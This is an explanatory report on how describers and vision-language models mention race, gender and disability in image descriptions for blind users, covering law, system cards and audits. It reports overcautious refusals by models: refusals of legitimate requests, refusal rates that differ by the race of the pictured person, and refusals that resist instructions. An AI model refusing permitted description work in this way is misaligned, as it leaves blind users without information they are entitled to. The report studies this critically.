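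*Describing Diversity* (Hutchinson, Thompson and Cock, 2020), a report from a project by VocalEyes and Royal Holloway, University of London, examined how theatre describers in Britain handle race, gender, disability, age and body shape. The researchers analysed audio introductions, which describe the characters and the set before a performance. According to *Erasure or over-exposure?*, they found that describers did not treat social groups equitably.

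*Erasure or over-exposure?* also gives a practical reason to mention such traits. Audiences need to tell characters apart to follow a play, and describers tend to help them by mentioning visible differences such as race, age and body shape. Leaving these out for everyone would be fair, but a listener might then struggle to tell five soldiers apart.

Unlike most people who write captions, theatres can ask the people they describe. The Stage's *Charity issues diversity recommendations for theatres using audio description* reports that VocalEyes developed a questionnaire for actors during several productions at the Donmar Warehouse in London. Asking the whole cast the same questions avoids asking only those who seem different. Theatre describers also have more room than caption writers. They can mention a character's appearance once in an audio introduction and then use the character's name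 for two hours, while a photo caption may have only one sentence.

According to Royal Holloway, the report influenced a policy at ITV, a British television company, which will investigate and introduce new guidance on how its audio description conveys race and other visible diversity. This departs from older advice to avoid describing these traits.

### Mention race for everyone, for no one, or where it matters

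The table compares different rules using the same 1,000 people. For the rule of mentioning race only where it matters, suppose that 200 of them appear on pages where race is relevant, and that half of these 200 are white. Under this rule, describers name everyone's race on those pages and nobody's elsewhere. The last column counts the mistakes a listener would make by assuming that every unlabelled person is white, if all labels are correct.

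| Rule | People whose race is mentioned | People wrongly taken for white |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal mention, as in the invented example | 134 | 180 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 0 |
| No one | 0 | 300 |
| Everyone, but only where race matters | 200 | 200 |

Mentioning race for everyone is the only rule that prevents all of this listener's mistakes. For the 20 conference portraits, it would add the word "white" 18 times, which takes about seven seconds to say at an ordinary pace. "With light skin" would take about three times as long. The extra time is acceptable for separate portraits, but not for a photograph of a 40-person choir, where the describer would have to summarise.

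The undue emphasis that a description can place on race is harder to measure. FutureLearn's *Creating audio description for equality diversity and inclusion*, an introduction to a Royal Holloway course, gives the example of a person covering their ears, eyes and mouth in three poses. Calling them "a Black person" or "a young, Black woman" changes the impression each time. Mentioning everyone's race avoids singling out any group, but some blind people still worry that listeners will hear about race far more often than sighted viewers would think about it.

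If describers skip the people whose race they are unsure about, they again mention race for some people and not others. Describing everyone's skin tone is more practical, though it gives listeners less information about race. Describers can't treat disability equally in this way, because they can't see that someone isn't disabled. They can at most mention every visible cane or wheelchair.

Never mentioning anyone's race adds no time or emphasis to a description. It also means that a missing label gives no clue about race, so the chance that an unlabelled person is white stays at 70%. But in the table, a listener who assumes that unlabelled people are white makes 300 mistakes under this rule, compared with 180 when race is mentioned unequally. Unequal labels are unfair, but they correct some of this listener's false assumptions, so removing them leaves the listener worse informed unless those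 assumptions also change. Describers may also unintentionally hint at race with words like "blonde" or "braids".

Mentioning race only where it matters is a compromise on length and emphasis, and it matches what many blind people say they want. But someone has to decide where race matters. A describer who thinks of white as the default may feel that it matters whenever a person who isn't white appears, and then the captions are as unequal as before.

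The describer can guard against this by deciding whether to mention race across the whole page before looking at who is in the pictures. The captions would then give everyone's race, including that of the white panellists, on the page about the panel on race and disability, and nobody's on the page about the sound system. The describer can check a caption by imagining the same photograph with a white speaker and asking whether the caption would say "white". Some listeners may still assume that everyone on the sound system page is white, but the captions won't have encouraged that assumption.

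Developers could apply the same rules to training data. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling annotators not to label gender or race, which amounts to mentioning them for no one. Otterbacher and colleagues suggest asking for a fixed number of each kind of detail, such as two concrete observations and two demographic characteristics, which comes closer to mentioning race and gender for everyone. Van Miltenburg is wary of removing bias from crowdsourced captions, because the result may no longer represent how people describe pictures. That concern matters much less for building a tool for blind users than for studying human language.

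Bhargava trained one model to write captions without gendered words and separate software to judge gender from the part of the image that contains the person, which kept a motorcycle or a kitchen from influencing the judgement. The system then put the gender words back into the captions. This method separates recognising a trait from mentioning it, so a developer could decide when to add the word and apply that decision to everybody. The software would still make mistakes about gender, but annotators' habits would no longer determine whose gender gets mentioned.

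## What the law says about inferring these traits from a picture

Even a developer willing to mention everyone's race equally has to find out whether the law lets software mention race at all. Suppose a blind person photographs a stranger at a bus stop, and an AI app describes her as "a Black woman with a white cane". In the European Union, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both restrict what companies may infer about people, and Illinois has a strict law on biometric privacy. But accessibility laws in Europe and the United States require businesses to give disabled people access to information. No court or regulator appears to have decided whether an AI description like this is lawful, or whether leaving out "Black" could be unlawful.

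The privacy rules mainly apply to companies. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, and the AI Act puts no duties on people who use AI in their private lives, so neither law restricts what a blind user can ask about a picture for personal use. The AI Act also doesn't apply to a museum employee who writes the same description without AI, though the GDPR may apply once the museum publishes it.

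### When a photograph becomes biometric data

Biometric data comes from measuring someone's body or behaviour, but the three laws define it differently.

| Law | What counts as biometric | When an ordinary photograph is affected |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Personal data from technical processing of bodily or behavioural features that allows or confirms unique identification | When software can use the result to identify the person, for example by computing a faceprint |
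| AI Act | The same, but without the condition about identification | When software processes the person's features, even if only to sort people into groups |
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Scans of the retina, iris, hand or face geometry, fingerprints and voiceprints, plus information based on these that is used to identify someone | Never by itself, but a scan of face geometry made from it can count |

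An earlier draft of the AI Act defined biometric data as narrowly as the GDPR does. Access Now's *Amendments to the AI Acts treatment of biometric categorisation* (2022) warned that a company could group people by ethnic origin using skin colour and then claim that it had used no biometric data. The final Act dropped the requirement that the data allow or confirm a person's unique identification.

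A VLM turns a whole picture into numbers and predicts words from them. It doesn't need to compare the face with a database, so the GDPR's definition of biometric data probably doesn't cover this process. The AI Act's definition might, because some of those numbers represent the person's face and skin. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of police searching footage for a thin woman in her thirties with light skin, dark hair and brown eyes. The Commission treats a search based on such bodily features as biometric categorisation, even without a template that could identify her. These features are much like the ones in an image description. Following someone by their red scarf, by contrast, uses no biometric data.

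These are the most likely answers for the sentence about the stranger:

| Provision | "Black" | "woman" | "with a white cane" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban in Article 5 | Unsettled | No | No |
| AI Act, high-risk list in Annex III | Possibly, if not banned | Probably not | Probably not |
| GDPR, special categories of data | Probably | No | Unsettled, but "blind" probably is covered |
| Illinois law | Not the word itself | Not the word itself | Not the words themselves |

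### The ban on inferring race

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits companies from selling or using biometric categorisation systems to infer a person's race, sexual orientation, sex life, union membership, or political, religious or philosophical views. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

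The Act defines a biometric categorisation system by its purpose, which is "assigning natural persons to specific categories on the basis of their biometric data". The developer of a general description app can therefore argue that the app's purpose is to describe pictures and that mentioning someone's race is incidental. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, support this argument because they limit the ban to systems whose objective is to infer one of the listed traits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also supports it, treating a system's objective and design as central.

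The argument that race is incidental is weaker if the company advertises that the app will tell blind people the race of those around them, or trains the app to state everyone's race. Stating everyone's race is the rule that treats people most equally, but it also makes this argument hardest to defend.

The European Commission distinguishes race from skin colour in the same guidelines. It would ban a system that claims to deduce someone's race from their voice, but not one that categorises people by skin or eye colour. "A woman with dark brown skin" is therefore legally much safer for a developer than "a Black woman", even though many listeners will infer the same race from both. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that companies may design systems that avoid explicit inference but still enable similar outcomes, and that it is unclear how the ban will apply to such systems.

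A summary of a crowd may also fall outside the ban, which covers only systems that categorise people individually. An app could perhaps call a choir "mostly white" if it judged the group as a whole. But if it classified each singer to get that answer, it probably couldn't rely on this exemption, because the Commission's examples of individual categorisation include software that counts people by age, gender or ethnicity.

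Article 5 exempts the "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images", and a description is a kind of label. But the European Commission's examples are labelling to balance training data or prevent discrimination, and sorting patients' images by skin or eye colour for diagnosis. Recital 30, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions sorting images by hair or eye colour (ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 30 AI systems for biometric categorisation*). The exemption helps researchers who label training images to look for bias much more than it helps the app, because one photograph is hardly a dataset and the app would be inferring race in order to tell someone. An archive that captions its whole collection would have a better, though untested, argument.

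The Act's definition also excludes categorisation that is both "ancillary to another commercial service" and "strictly necessary for objective technical reasons". The Commission suggests that filters for trying on products in an online shop could qualify. Automatic alt text on a social network might meet the first condition because it depends on the network. It would probably not meet the second, since Facebook's tool has described photographs without naming anyone's race.

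There is no exception for accessibility, although the Commission considered blind people when it interpreted a separate ban on recognising emotions at work and in education. That ban has an exception for medical reasons, which the Commission's guidelines say can cover helping blind people. This reading is generous, since the same guidelines limit therapeutic uses to certified medical devices. The ban on inferring race has no medical exception, so the same reasoning can't exempt a description app.

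The ban also has no exception for consent. But it wouldn't apply if the woman at the bus stop has told the describer that she is Black, because the software can repeat the word without inferring anything from her body. Letting the photographed person decide is therefore the safest way to include race.

The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, although the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, relies on them in *Prohibited practices*, its overview of the bans. The ban probably doesn't cover a general assistant that occasionally mentions someone's race, but a developer who relies on this takes a real risk until a court rules.

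### Gender, disability and the high-risk list

Article 5 doesn't list gender or disability. They could matter only under Annex III, which classes a system as high-risk if its maker intends it for biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes". Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their data, arrange human oversight and register the system, but these duties won't prevent the system from describing anyone. The EU postponed the duties in July 2026, and Legal 500 gives the new start date as 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

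In both sets of guidelines, the Commission ties this entry to the traits listed in Article 9(1) of the GDPR. Gender isn't one of them, though it could be called a protected attribute because EU law prohibits sex discrimination. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, includes a table of the draft's examples that also places gender classification for advertising outside the high-risk category. It is hard to see why using "woman" in a description for a blind person would be treated more strictly.

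Disability is different because the GDPR counts it as health data. Software that inferred Down's syndrome from a face might be high-risk. But a cane isn't part of the body, and the 2025 guidelines exclude categorisation by clothes and accessories. Their examples include crosses, which suggest a religion about as strongly as a white cane suggests blindness. The exclusion therefore probably covers even software that describes someone as "blind", if it relied only on the cane.

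If the ban doesn't cover describing someone as "Black", doing so may still make a system high-risk, because Article 9(1) covers racial and ethnic origin. SRD Rechtsanwälte's table lists categorisation by ethnic origin as high-risk. Article 5 mentions only race, so describing someone as "Korean" might fall under the lighter high-risk rules even if describing someone as "Black" is banned. No ruling has tested this difference.

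Makers can claim an exemption if their system poses no significant risk. The European Commission's draft mentions software that converts human-checked content into an accessible form. A museum could use this exemption for software that shortens the museum's own descriptions, but the exemption doesn't fit an app that writes a description from the picture alone.

Under a separate duty that has applied since August 2026, organisations that use biometric categorisation must tell the people exposed to it, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*. A conference that ran such software on its speakers' portraits would have to inform the speakers, but the blind person at the bus stop would not have to inform the stranger.

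### The GDPR is stricter about the words

Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the processing of data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, along with health data and several other special categories. It applies wherever the data comes from, even if a company's model used no biometrics. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the restriction applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.

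On this reading, "Black" is probably special category data when it describes an identifiable person. "Dark brown skin" may be too, if it reveals racial origin, so describing visible features gives a developer less protection under the GDPR than under the AI Act. The GDPR's recitals do, however, rule out systematically treating photographs as special category data.

On disability, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, says in its video surveillance guidance that footage of someone in a wheelchair isn't health data by itself, but that Article 9 applies if someone processes the footage to deduce health information. Describing a person as "with a white cane" stays close to what the image shows, whereas "blind" is a deduction. The Court of Justice had already taken a broad view of health data in 2003, when it held that a Swedish parish volunteer had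 published such data by writing on her website that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time.

"Woman" is ordinary personal data, but it still has to be accurate. In 2025, the Court ruled that Hungary had to correct the gender recorded for a transgender refugee and could not demand proof of surgery. Although that case concerned an official register, it gives the non-binary conference speaker a good argument for having "woman" removed from the conference page.

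The GDPR lets a company process special category data with explicit consent, but this must come from the person described, so a blind user can't give it on a stranger's behalf. Another exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, such as a speaker's published biography, which doesn't help with a stranger either. Governments could pass a law to permit such descriptions on grounds of substantial public interest, but the GDPR has no ready-made exception for accessibility. Read strictly, the GDPR is therefore a bigger obstacle than the AI Act to describing someone as Black, though no regulator appears to have enforced it against image descriptions. The Future of Privacy Forum calls for guidance on cases where the GDPR would permit what the AI Act bans.

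### Illinois regulates the scan

The Illinois law expressly excludes photographs, demographic data and physical descriptions such as height and hair colour from its definition of a biometric identifier, so it is no reason to avoid the words "Black", "woman" or "white cane" themselves.

A developer can break Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act if its software scans the geometry of a person's face to describe them without first getting their written consent. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case about the face templates it used to suggest names for people in photos. But in 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in *Zellmer v. Meta* that the law did not cover face measurements that couldn't identify anyone. This should help developers of vision-language models that only describe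 people, although Illinois courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of their state's law.

### Whether accessibility law requires the missing words

The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025 to certain products and services, including smartphones, e-books, consumer banking and online shops. Service providers must offer an alternative presentation of any non-text content. The Act doesn't list what this alternative should include, and it never mentions race or gender.

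In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires businesses open to the public to communicate effectively with disabled customers. Its regulations let a business provide a "qualified reader", who must read "effectively, accurately, and impartially". A blind customer could argue that a description isn't impartial if it leaves out race without saying so. But the rule concerns people who read aloud, and courts disagree about how far the law covers websites. A 2024 regulation requires state and local governments to follow W3C's web standards, which require a text alternative to serve an "equivalent purpose".

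That test can require describing someone's appearance. If an online shop shows a foundation on a model's face, the picture's purpose is to show how the shade looks on her skin, so alt text that left out her skin tone would not serve that purpose for a blind shopper. The model's race and gender would matter much less. No court appears to have decided even a simple case like this.

These laws mostly govern how organisations present their own content, so they apply even less to a photograph the user takes of a stranger at a bus stop. The developer may have to make its app's buttons work with a screen reader, but neither law clearly requires the model to describe the stranger as "Black" or a "woman".

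A company therefore risks large penalties for saying too much about race in Europe, and it faces little legal risk for saying too little. In Europe, a cautious company might describe skin tone and mention race only when the person has supplied it. It might also avoid making face templates anywhere. These laws give much less reason for caution about gender and white canes, so a developer that leaves out "woman" everywhere or refuses to mention a cane does so mostly by choice.

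## What vision-language models say about people by default

The law leaves developers a lot of choice, especially about gender and access devices, so what a blind user hears depends largely on how developers build their models and apps. In a default description, a VLM has to state, hedge, omit or refuse to give each trait without knowing whether the user wants it, and it may treat gender differently from race.

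### Recognising the four behaviours

A model can state a person's gender with a pronoun or a job title, as in "She is holding a microphone" or "a businessman", as well as with a phrase like "a woman". A tester who searches only for "man" and "woman" would miss the pronoun. The tester also has to check which trait a hedge applies to. In "a woman who appears to be in her thirties", the hedge applies to the age but not the gender.

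Omission is harder to interpret. A model that writes "a person" may have classified the speaker as a woman and left that out, may have been unable to determine the speaker's gender, or may call everybody a person. Asking whether the speaker is a man or a woman separates some of these cases, since the model may answer, reply that the picture doesn't show it, or decline. Trying other pictures also helps. If a model writes "person" for one speaker and "man" for the next, it isn't following a general rule against gender words.

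*VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) identifies three forms of refusal: a blank reply, a disclaimer about not judging people by their appearance without an answer, and an explicit "I cannot describe this person." A blind user may not be able to tell a blank reply from a failed upload. A model can also refuse in part, describing the suit and the lectern but refusing to state the speaker's race.

VLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so one output doesn't establish a default. A model may describe the person in a photograph as "a woman" in one answer and "a person" in the next. Liao and colleagues therefore collected ten answers for each pair of picture and question. A tester who does this can report, for example, that a model stated the speaker's gender in eight answers out of ten.

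### Captions, safety training, instructions and apps

A vision-language model initially copies patterns in its training captions, such as mentioning race for some people and not others, even though no one chose these patterns as a policy.

Developers then train the model further on examples of the answers they want. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on its first widely available model that accepted images, gives one example. A user sends a photo of a person and asks about their personality type, and the desired answer is "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." This safety training can teach a model to hedge as well as refuse, depending on the answers the developer rewards.

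The system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer sends to the model along with the user's message, usually without the user seeing it. A company can use it to request any of the four behaviours and can change it in minutes. When Girrbach and colleagues had models label people in web images by race, they told the models to choose a race only when there were clear visual cues. That instruction would work well here.

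An app can change the picture before the model receives it. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) warned users that OpenAI's system might blur faces during the test of Be My AI. A model that receives a blurred face will leave out the smile, even if the captions it was trained on described smiles well.

Outsiders can learn something about why a model does or doesn't describe someone by changing one thing at a time. If the model describes a face when they use it directly but not through an app, the app or its system prompt is probably responsible. They can't easily tell whether a closed model learned a habit from captions or from safety training, because the company publishes neither dataset.

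Safety training often concerns direct questions, so its effect on default descriptions is hard to predict. A model could refuse to answer "What race is she?" but still write "an Asian woman" when asked to describe the picture. GPT-4V may have done this. OpenAI added refusals for most requests about sensitive traits, but in the GPT-4V descriptions that Huang and colleagues collected, "Asian" was the most distinctive word for Asian people. OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime, so this evidence is only suggestive.

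### Naming a person and describing one

Naming a person requires identifying them, but a model can describe a broad smile and grey hair without doing so.

OpenAI's early safeguards limited what Be My AI could say about people. OpenAI and Be My Eyes tested the tool from March to early August 2023 with nearly 200 blind and low-vision people, and by September the group had grown to 16,000, who requested 25,000 descriptions a day. During the test, the tool stopped describing people and blurred their faces, though it still described their surroundings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, which cites the New York Times. Be My Eyes told users that it was asking for "basic facial and human descriptions", not facial identification, which raised complicated legal issues. It warned that the app might refuse or fail to process some photos of people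 while the two companies looked for a solution.

OpenAI accepted the distinction. In the system card, published a week later, it said it was designing safeguards that would let Be My Eyes describe people's faces and features without naming anyone. It also hoped to "someday" find a way for blind people to identify others.

For GPT-4V in general, OpenAI listed three kinds of request about people that the model would refuse:

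| Kind of request | OpenAI's examples | Published refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is this? Are these two pictures of the same person? | Over 98% |
| Sensitive traits | Age, race | None |
| Ungrounded inference, meaning a conclusion that the picture and text don't support | "Who is more dangerous?", "what job does she have?" | 100% |

OpenAI lists tests of how often the model identified race, gender and age correctly, but not of how often it refused, which is the figure that matters most for image descriptions. It is also unclear which traits the refusal rule covers. OpenAI tested gender recognition but didn't include gender or disability among its examples of traits the model refuses to give. A question about disability might count as a request for a sensitive trait, an ungrounded inference or neither, depending on whether the picture shows a wheelchair.

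Inaccuracy was one reason for these refusals, but OpenAI also argued that a model equally accurate for every group could still harm some groups more than others, depending on how people used it. Better recognition alone would therefore not have been enough for the company to lift the rule.

OpenAI also trained the model to keep its refusals short. After this training, half of its refusals to make ungrounded inferences met OpenAI's standard for conciseness, up from 7.5%. Short refusals save screen reader users time, but a user who hears only "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" gets no hint that the model might describe the person's hair and clothes instead.

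OpenAI described its approach as conservative and its refusals as "fairly broad but imperfect". It left open whether models should infer gender or race from pictures, and whether visually impaired people should "receive special consideration".

### When to hedge and when to refuse

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) drew a finer distinction between conclusions about a speaker that the audio can't support and those that it might. It calls the first kind ungrounded inference, and its examples include race, gender identity, religion, intelligence and eye colour. The second kind, sensitive trait attribution, covers what a listener could plausibly work out, such as accent or nationality. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for the first kind and to hedge its answers to requests for the second, as in "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent." An early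 version of the model handled 60% of such requests correctly, and the released version handled 84%.

The distinction would be useful for image descriptions, but it would have to be adapted, because a close-up photograph shows eye colour and a voice doesn't. Gender identity would still be an ungrounded inference, because a face doesn't show it any more than a voice does. A model following the same logic could say that the speaker in the conference photograph appears to be a woman, but would decline to say how the speaker identifies. Race would be harder to classify, since people disagree about how far a photograph shows it.

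OpenAI does not make this extension itself. In the GPT-4o card, it says only that it updated its vision safeguards as appropriate and found no vision risks beyond those in its earlier cards. The card is therefore not evidence that GPT-4o hedged about people in pictures.

The card does show how a rule against naming people can make a model refuse requests it should answer. OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices but to answer when the words identified the speaker, as with a famous quotation. The released model refused 98% of the requests it should have refused, but answered only 83% of those it should have answered. The same could happen with pictures. A model strongly trained against naming people might decline to read out a name badge on the conference speaker, even though reading it would involve no face recognition.

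*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior". One principle in the October 2025 edition commits OpenAI to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI" (OpenAI, 2025). Read literally, this protects the person using the model more clearly than the person in the photograph, who usually isn't interacting with any AI. The principle is also too general to settle whether a default description should include "woman", "appears to be a woman" or neither.

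### Gender: one photograph and three tools

In *Prompt injections as a tool for preserving identity in GAI image descriptions*, Glazko and Mankoff (2025) gave GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Be My AI a photograph of a non-binary, autistic member of their team wearing a gender-neutral suit and glasses. They asked each one for a description and then, in the same conversation, for a story about the person, a professional biography and a dialogue in which the person introduces themselves.

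The tools mostly described the person as a woman. Only Gemini used gender-neutral words in its description, and it dropped them in later answers. One of the 12 answers represented the person's gender correctly, and none mentioned autism or any other disability. Glazko and Mankoff propose that people could use their own pictures to tell AI tools how they identify.

Only the first request resembles what a blind user would ask to learn who is in a picture, because the last three asked the tools to invent something. On that first request, two of the three tools stated the wrong gender. This result comes from a single photograph, and another could have given a different one, but it fits the larger test, in which InternVL2-8B hardly ever chose "nonbinary".

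Gemini may first describe "a person in a suit" to a blind user, then say "she" when the user asks a follow-up question. The user could reasonably take the pronoun as new information from the image, when it may only be a guess. A developer who wants neutral wording therefore has to test whole conversations, not just the first description.

Models don't always guess "woman" when gender is unclear. The title of *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) suggests the opposite tendency, and Bhargava's human annotators tended to guess "man" when a figure was barely visible. A model could lean towards "woman" for a clearly visible person in a gender-neutral suit and "man" for a distant snowboarder, because the two images are ambiguous in different ways.

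The case study is weaker evidence about disability. Autism doesn't show in a photograph, so a tool that left it out described the picture correctly. Someone who thinks people should decide how they are described could still object that the description omits part of who the person is, but a better model couldn't have detected autism from the photograph. To test whether models leave out disability by default, researchers would need pictures that show a sign of disability, such as the conference speaker's cane.

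### Race: whose pictures get a refusal

Liao and colleagues tested whether models respond differently to people of different races when the question doesn't mention race. They generated ten images for each of five groups, varying the people's age and gender and the setting. They then asked six models ten questions about each image, ten times each, giving 1,000 answers per group from each model. Six questions were about something visible, such as "Describe this person." The other four called for guesses about character, such as "What kind of personality might this person have?"

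Four of the models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, almost never refused. The other two refused often, and more often for some groups than others.

| Percentage of answers counted as refusals | Qwen2-VL | Phi-3.5-Vision | Highest of the other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 51 | 65 | 2 |
| Hispanic | 41 | 61 | 2 |
| White | 37 | 58 | 2 |
| Middle Eastern | 38 | 49 | 1 |
| Black | 35 | 54 | 2 |

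Refusing is often the right response to a question about a stranger's personality, so these rates are less alarming than they look. A model that refused only the four personality questions out of ten would have a 40% refusal rate, the same as Qwen2-VL's average across the five groups. The rates also include disclaimers and blank replies. Only about a quarter of Qwen2-VL's refusals were explicit, more than half were disclaimers, and the rest were blank. About two-thirds of Phi-3.5-Vision's refusals were explicit.

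Both models refused most often when the picture showed an Asian person. Liao and colleagues report that the gaps between groups also appeared when they looked only at questions about visible things, and again with real photographs from FairFace. They think the wording of the refusals points to a policy against judging people by appearance, but such a policy doesn't explain why the models refused more often for pictures of Asian people. With only ten images per group, a few unusual pictures could account for part of the difference. Both models are also small and old by current standards.

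If a current model refused to describe Asian people more often than Black people, a blind user might never notice, because each refusal would look like ordinary caution. Human captioners create a similar inequality when they mention race only for some people, but they still describe everyone.

The study doesn't measure how often the models mentioned race in the answers they did give. A model could answer every request and still write "an Asian woman" for one picture and "a woman" for the next. Huang and colleagues' lists of distinctive words don't give these rates either. A proper test would use the same plain request for every picture and report the share of answers that state, hedge, omit or refuse to give race for each group, including white people.

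### Disability: what a word in the prompt does to the description

The largest of these audits, *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, tests 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and GPT-4o, on 200 realistic computer-generated images of people at work and in everyday activities. Each model received the neutral request "Describe the person in the image", and then versions that added "considering they may have" a disability, one for each of nine categories. Each model therefore gave 1,800 descriptions to compare with a neutral description of the same image.

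The pictures show no particular disability, so any change in the description comes from the wording of the request. In the audit's example of a person working at a desk, a neutral description mentions a tidy office, a lamp and framed pictures. When the request suggests a mental health condition, the description calls the person "seemingly withdrawn and tense" and says the lighting may reflect emotional strain.

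Another AI model, Qwen2.5-72B, checked each pair of descriptions for speculation beyond the neutral description, stereotypes such as calling the person inspiring, pitying language, and refusals. The table shows the speculation and refusal results for seven of the models, with and without one extra sentence in the request. That sentence asked for a factual and neutral description that avoids "assumptions, stereotypes or character judgments".

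| Model | Speculation (%) | Speculation with the added sentence (%) | Refusal (%) | Refusal with the added sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 37 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0 | 42 | 41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45 | 0 | 22 | 41 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 43 | 12 | 35 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94 | 32 | 0 | 0 |

Across all 15 models, speculation averaged 44% without the added sentence and 6% with it. Stereotypes and pitying language were already much rarer, at 14% or less for every model, and the sentence almost eliminated them. An app maker could add a similar sentence to the system prompt.

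GPT-4o's score for speculation is low partly because it refused, wholly or partly, much more often than most of the other models, and a description with no information about a person can't contain speculation about them. The added sentence ended nearly all of Mistral's refusals but hardly changed GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o's refusals probably come from something that a polite instruction doesn't override, such as safety training. GPT-4o mini's rise from 22% to 41% is doubtful, because its scores for two other measures after the change are identical to GPT-4o's to two decimal places, which suggests a mistake in the table.

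GPT-4o mini also refused in fewer than 2% of cases in the study by Liao and colleagues, whose questions never mentioned disability. The two studies used different pictures and definitions of refusal, but the contrast suggests that naming a disability in a request can itself trigger a refusal.

The models speculated most often when the request mentioned autism and similar conditions (73%), followed by hearing impairments (59%). The rate for visual impairments was 40%. The models refused most often, and speculated least, when the request mentioned genetic and developmental conditions such as Down's syndrome. They also speculated more about men than women and more about white people than Black people. Their descriptions of Black women stayed closest to what was visible.

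*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* has several weaknesses as evidence. The judge never saw the pictures, so it could mistake a true detail for speculation if the neutral description had left it out. Human annotators checked the method on 120 answers, all about visual impairment and none from Claude, Gemini, Grok or the GPT models. According to the abstract, the annotators had lived experience of disability, but the appendix describes one who had worked with accessibility technology and one sighted researcher. The scores for emotional tone are unreliable, since GPT-4o scores 86% in one table and 29% in another on what should be the same measurement. The findings on speculation are more reliable because the differences are so large.

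The audit tests how models describe people when someone suggests a disability, so it doesn't show what they say about disabled people by default, such as whether they mention a wheelchair unasked. Its guidelines recommend mentioning a disability only when it is visible or necessary for understanding the scene, but the researchers did not score the models on this because their requests had already brought up disability. They suggest studying pictures with visible assistive technology next.

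The result still matters for default descriptions, because if "blind" in a request leads a model to write about struggle or courage, a white cane in the picture could too. The audit can't confirm this, since it attributes the speculation to models relying too heavily on the text they receive, and a cane would reach the model through the image.

The researchers also trained two small models to speculate less, using 1,045 photographs, each of one person. Whenever the judge objected to the description that took a disability into account, they rewarded the neutral description instead. This reduced speculation more than the added sentence did. But the neutral descriptions came from a request that didn't mention disability, so a model trained this way might also learn to leave disability out. Before using this method, a developer should check that the model still mentions a white cane.

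### Telling the model that the user is blind

None of the prompts in these audits identified the person asking as blind. A developer who wanted to give blind users fuller descriptions could let them say in the conversation that they are blind, or give an app for blind people its own settings, as OpenAI planned to do for Be My Eyes.

Relying on what users say about themselves is simple and would work in any general-purpose assistant, but a model can't verify the claim. If "I'm blind" makes it describe a stranger's apparent race, anybody who types those words gets the same description. This is a serious objection to letting blind users learn strangers' names, since a stalker could make the same claim. It is a much weaker objection to describing skin colour, hair or a white cane, which a sighted person who lies can already see in the picture. Separate settings for an app are harder to exploit,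 but they don't help blind people who use another assistant.

An app made for blind people doesn't necessarily describe people more carefully than a general assistant does. In Glazko and Mankoff's case study, Be My AI and GPT-4o both got the person's gender wrong, while Gemini, a general assistant, avoided the mistake in its first answer.

A researcher could test the effect of "I'm blind" fairly easily by giving a model the conference photograph with the request "Describe this picture", then repeating the request with that sentence added. They would need to do this many times with many photographs, and record the four behaviours separately for race, gender and disability, because the sentence might make a model more likely to mention skin colour without changing its descriptions of gender. They would also need a comparison sentence, such as "I'm a teacher", since any extra information about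 the user might lengthen the answer.

The disability audit is a reason to read the resulting descriptions as well as count the traits in them. A user who writes "I'm blind" is mentioning a disability, although it is their own. If a model responds to such words with speculation or pity, it might give blind users more unsupported remarks along with more details about the speaker.

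## Whether model defaults match what blind users ask for

*Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025) reproduces a version of the instructions that Be My Eyes gives the model behind Be My AI. They tell the model that it is assisting a blind person, allow it to describe adult content, and ask it to begin the first description with a noun phrase where that is natural. They contain no rule about race, gender or disability. If this version is complete, Be My Eyes left those choices to the model. A description of a portrait that starts with a noun phrase will usually start with "a woman", "a man" or "a person", so its second word either states a gender or leaves it out.

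No study appears to have directly measured whether models' default descriptions of people suit blind users. Researchers would need to record what a model writes about the people in a set of photographs and ask blind users what they had wanted to know about the same people. In existing studies, researchers instead ask users what they remember about an app, or follow them as they use it on a wide range of things, including yogurt and airplane windows.

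### What users of Be My AI reported

The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Visual Perception*, a study that included interviews with 14 visually impaired users of Be My AI, ten of them blind. The interviewers asked whether the app described people's identities accurately and appropriately. The researchers also examined 50 of the app's descriptions, 22 from four participants and 28 from social media and blogs.

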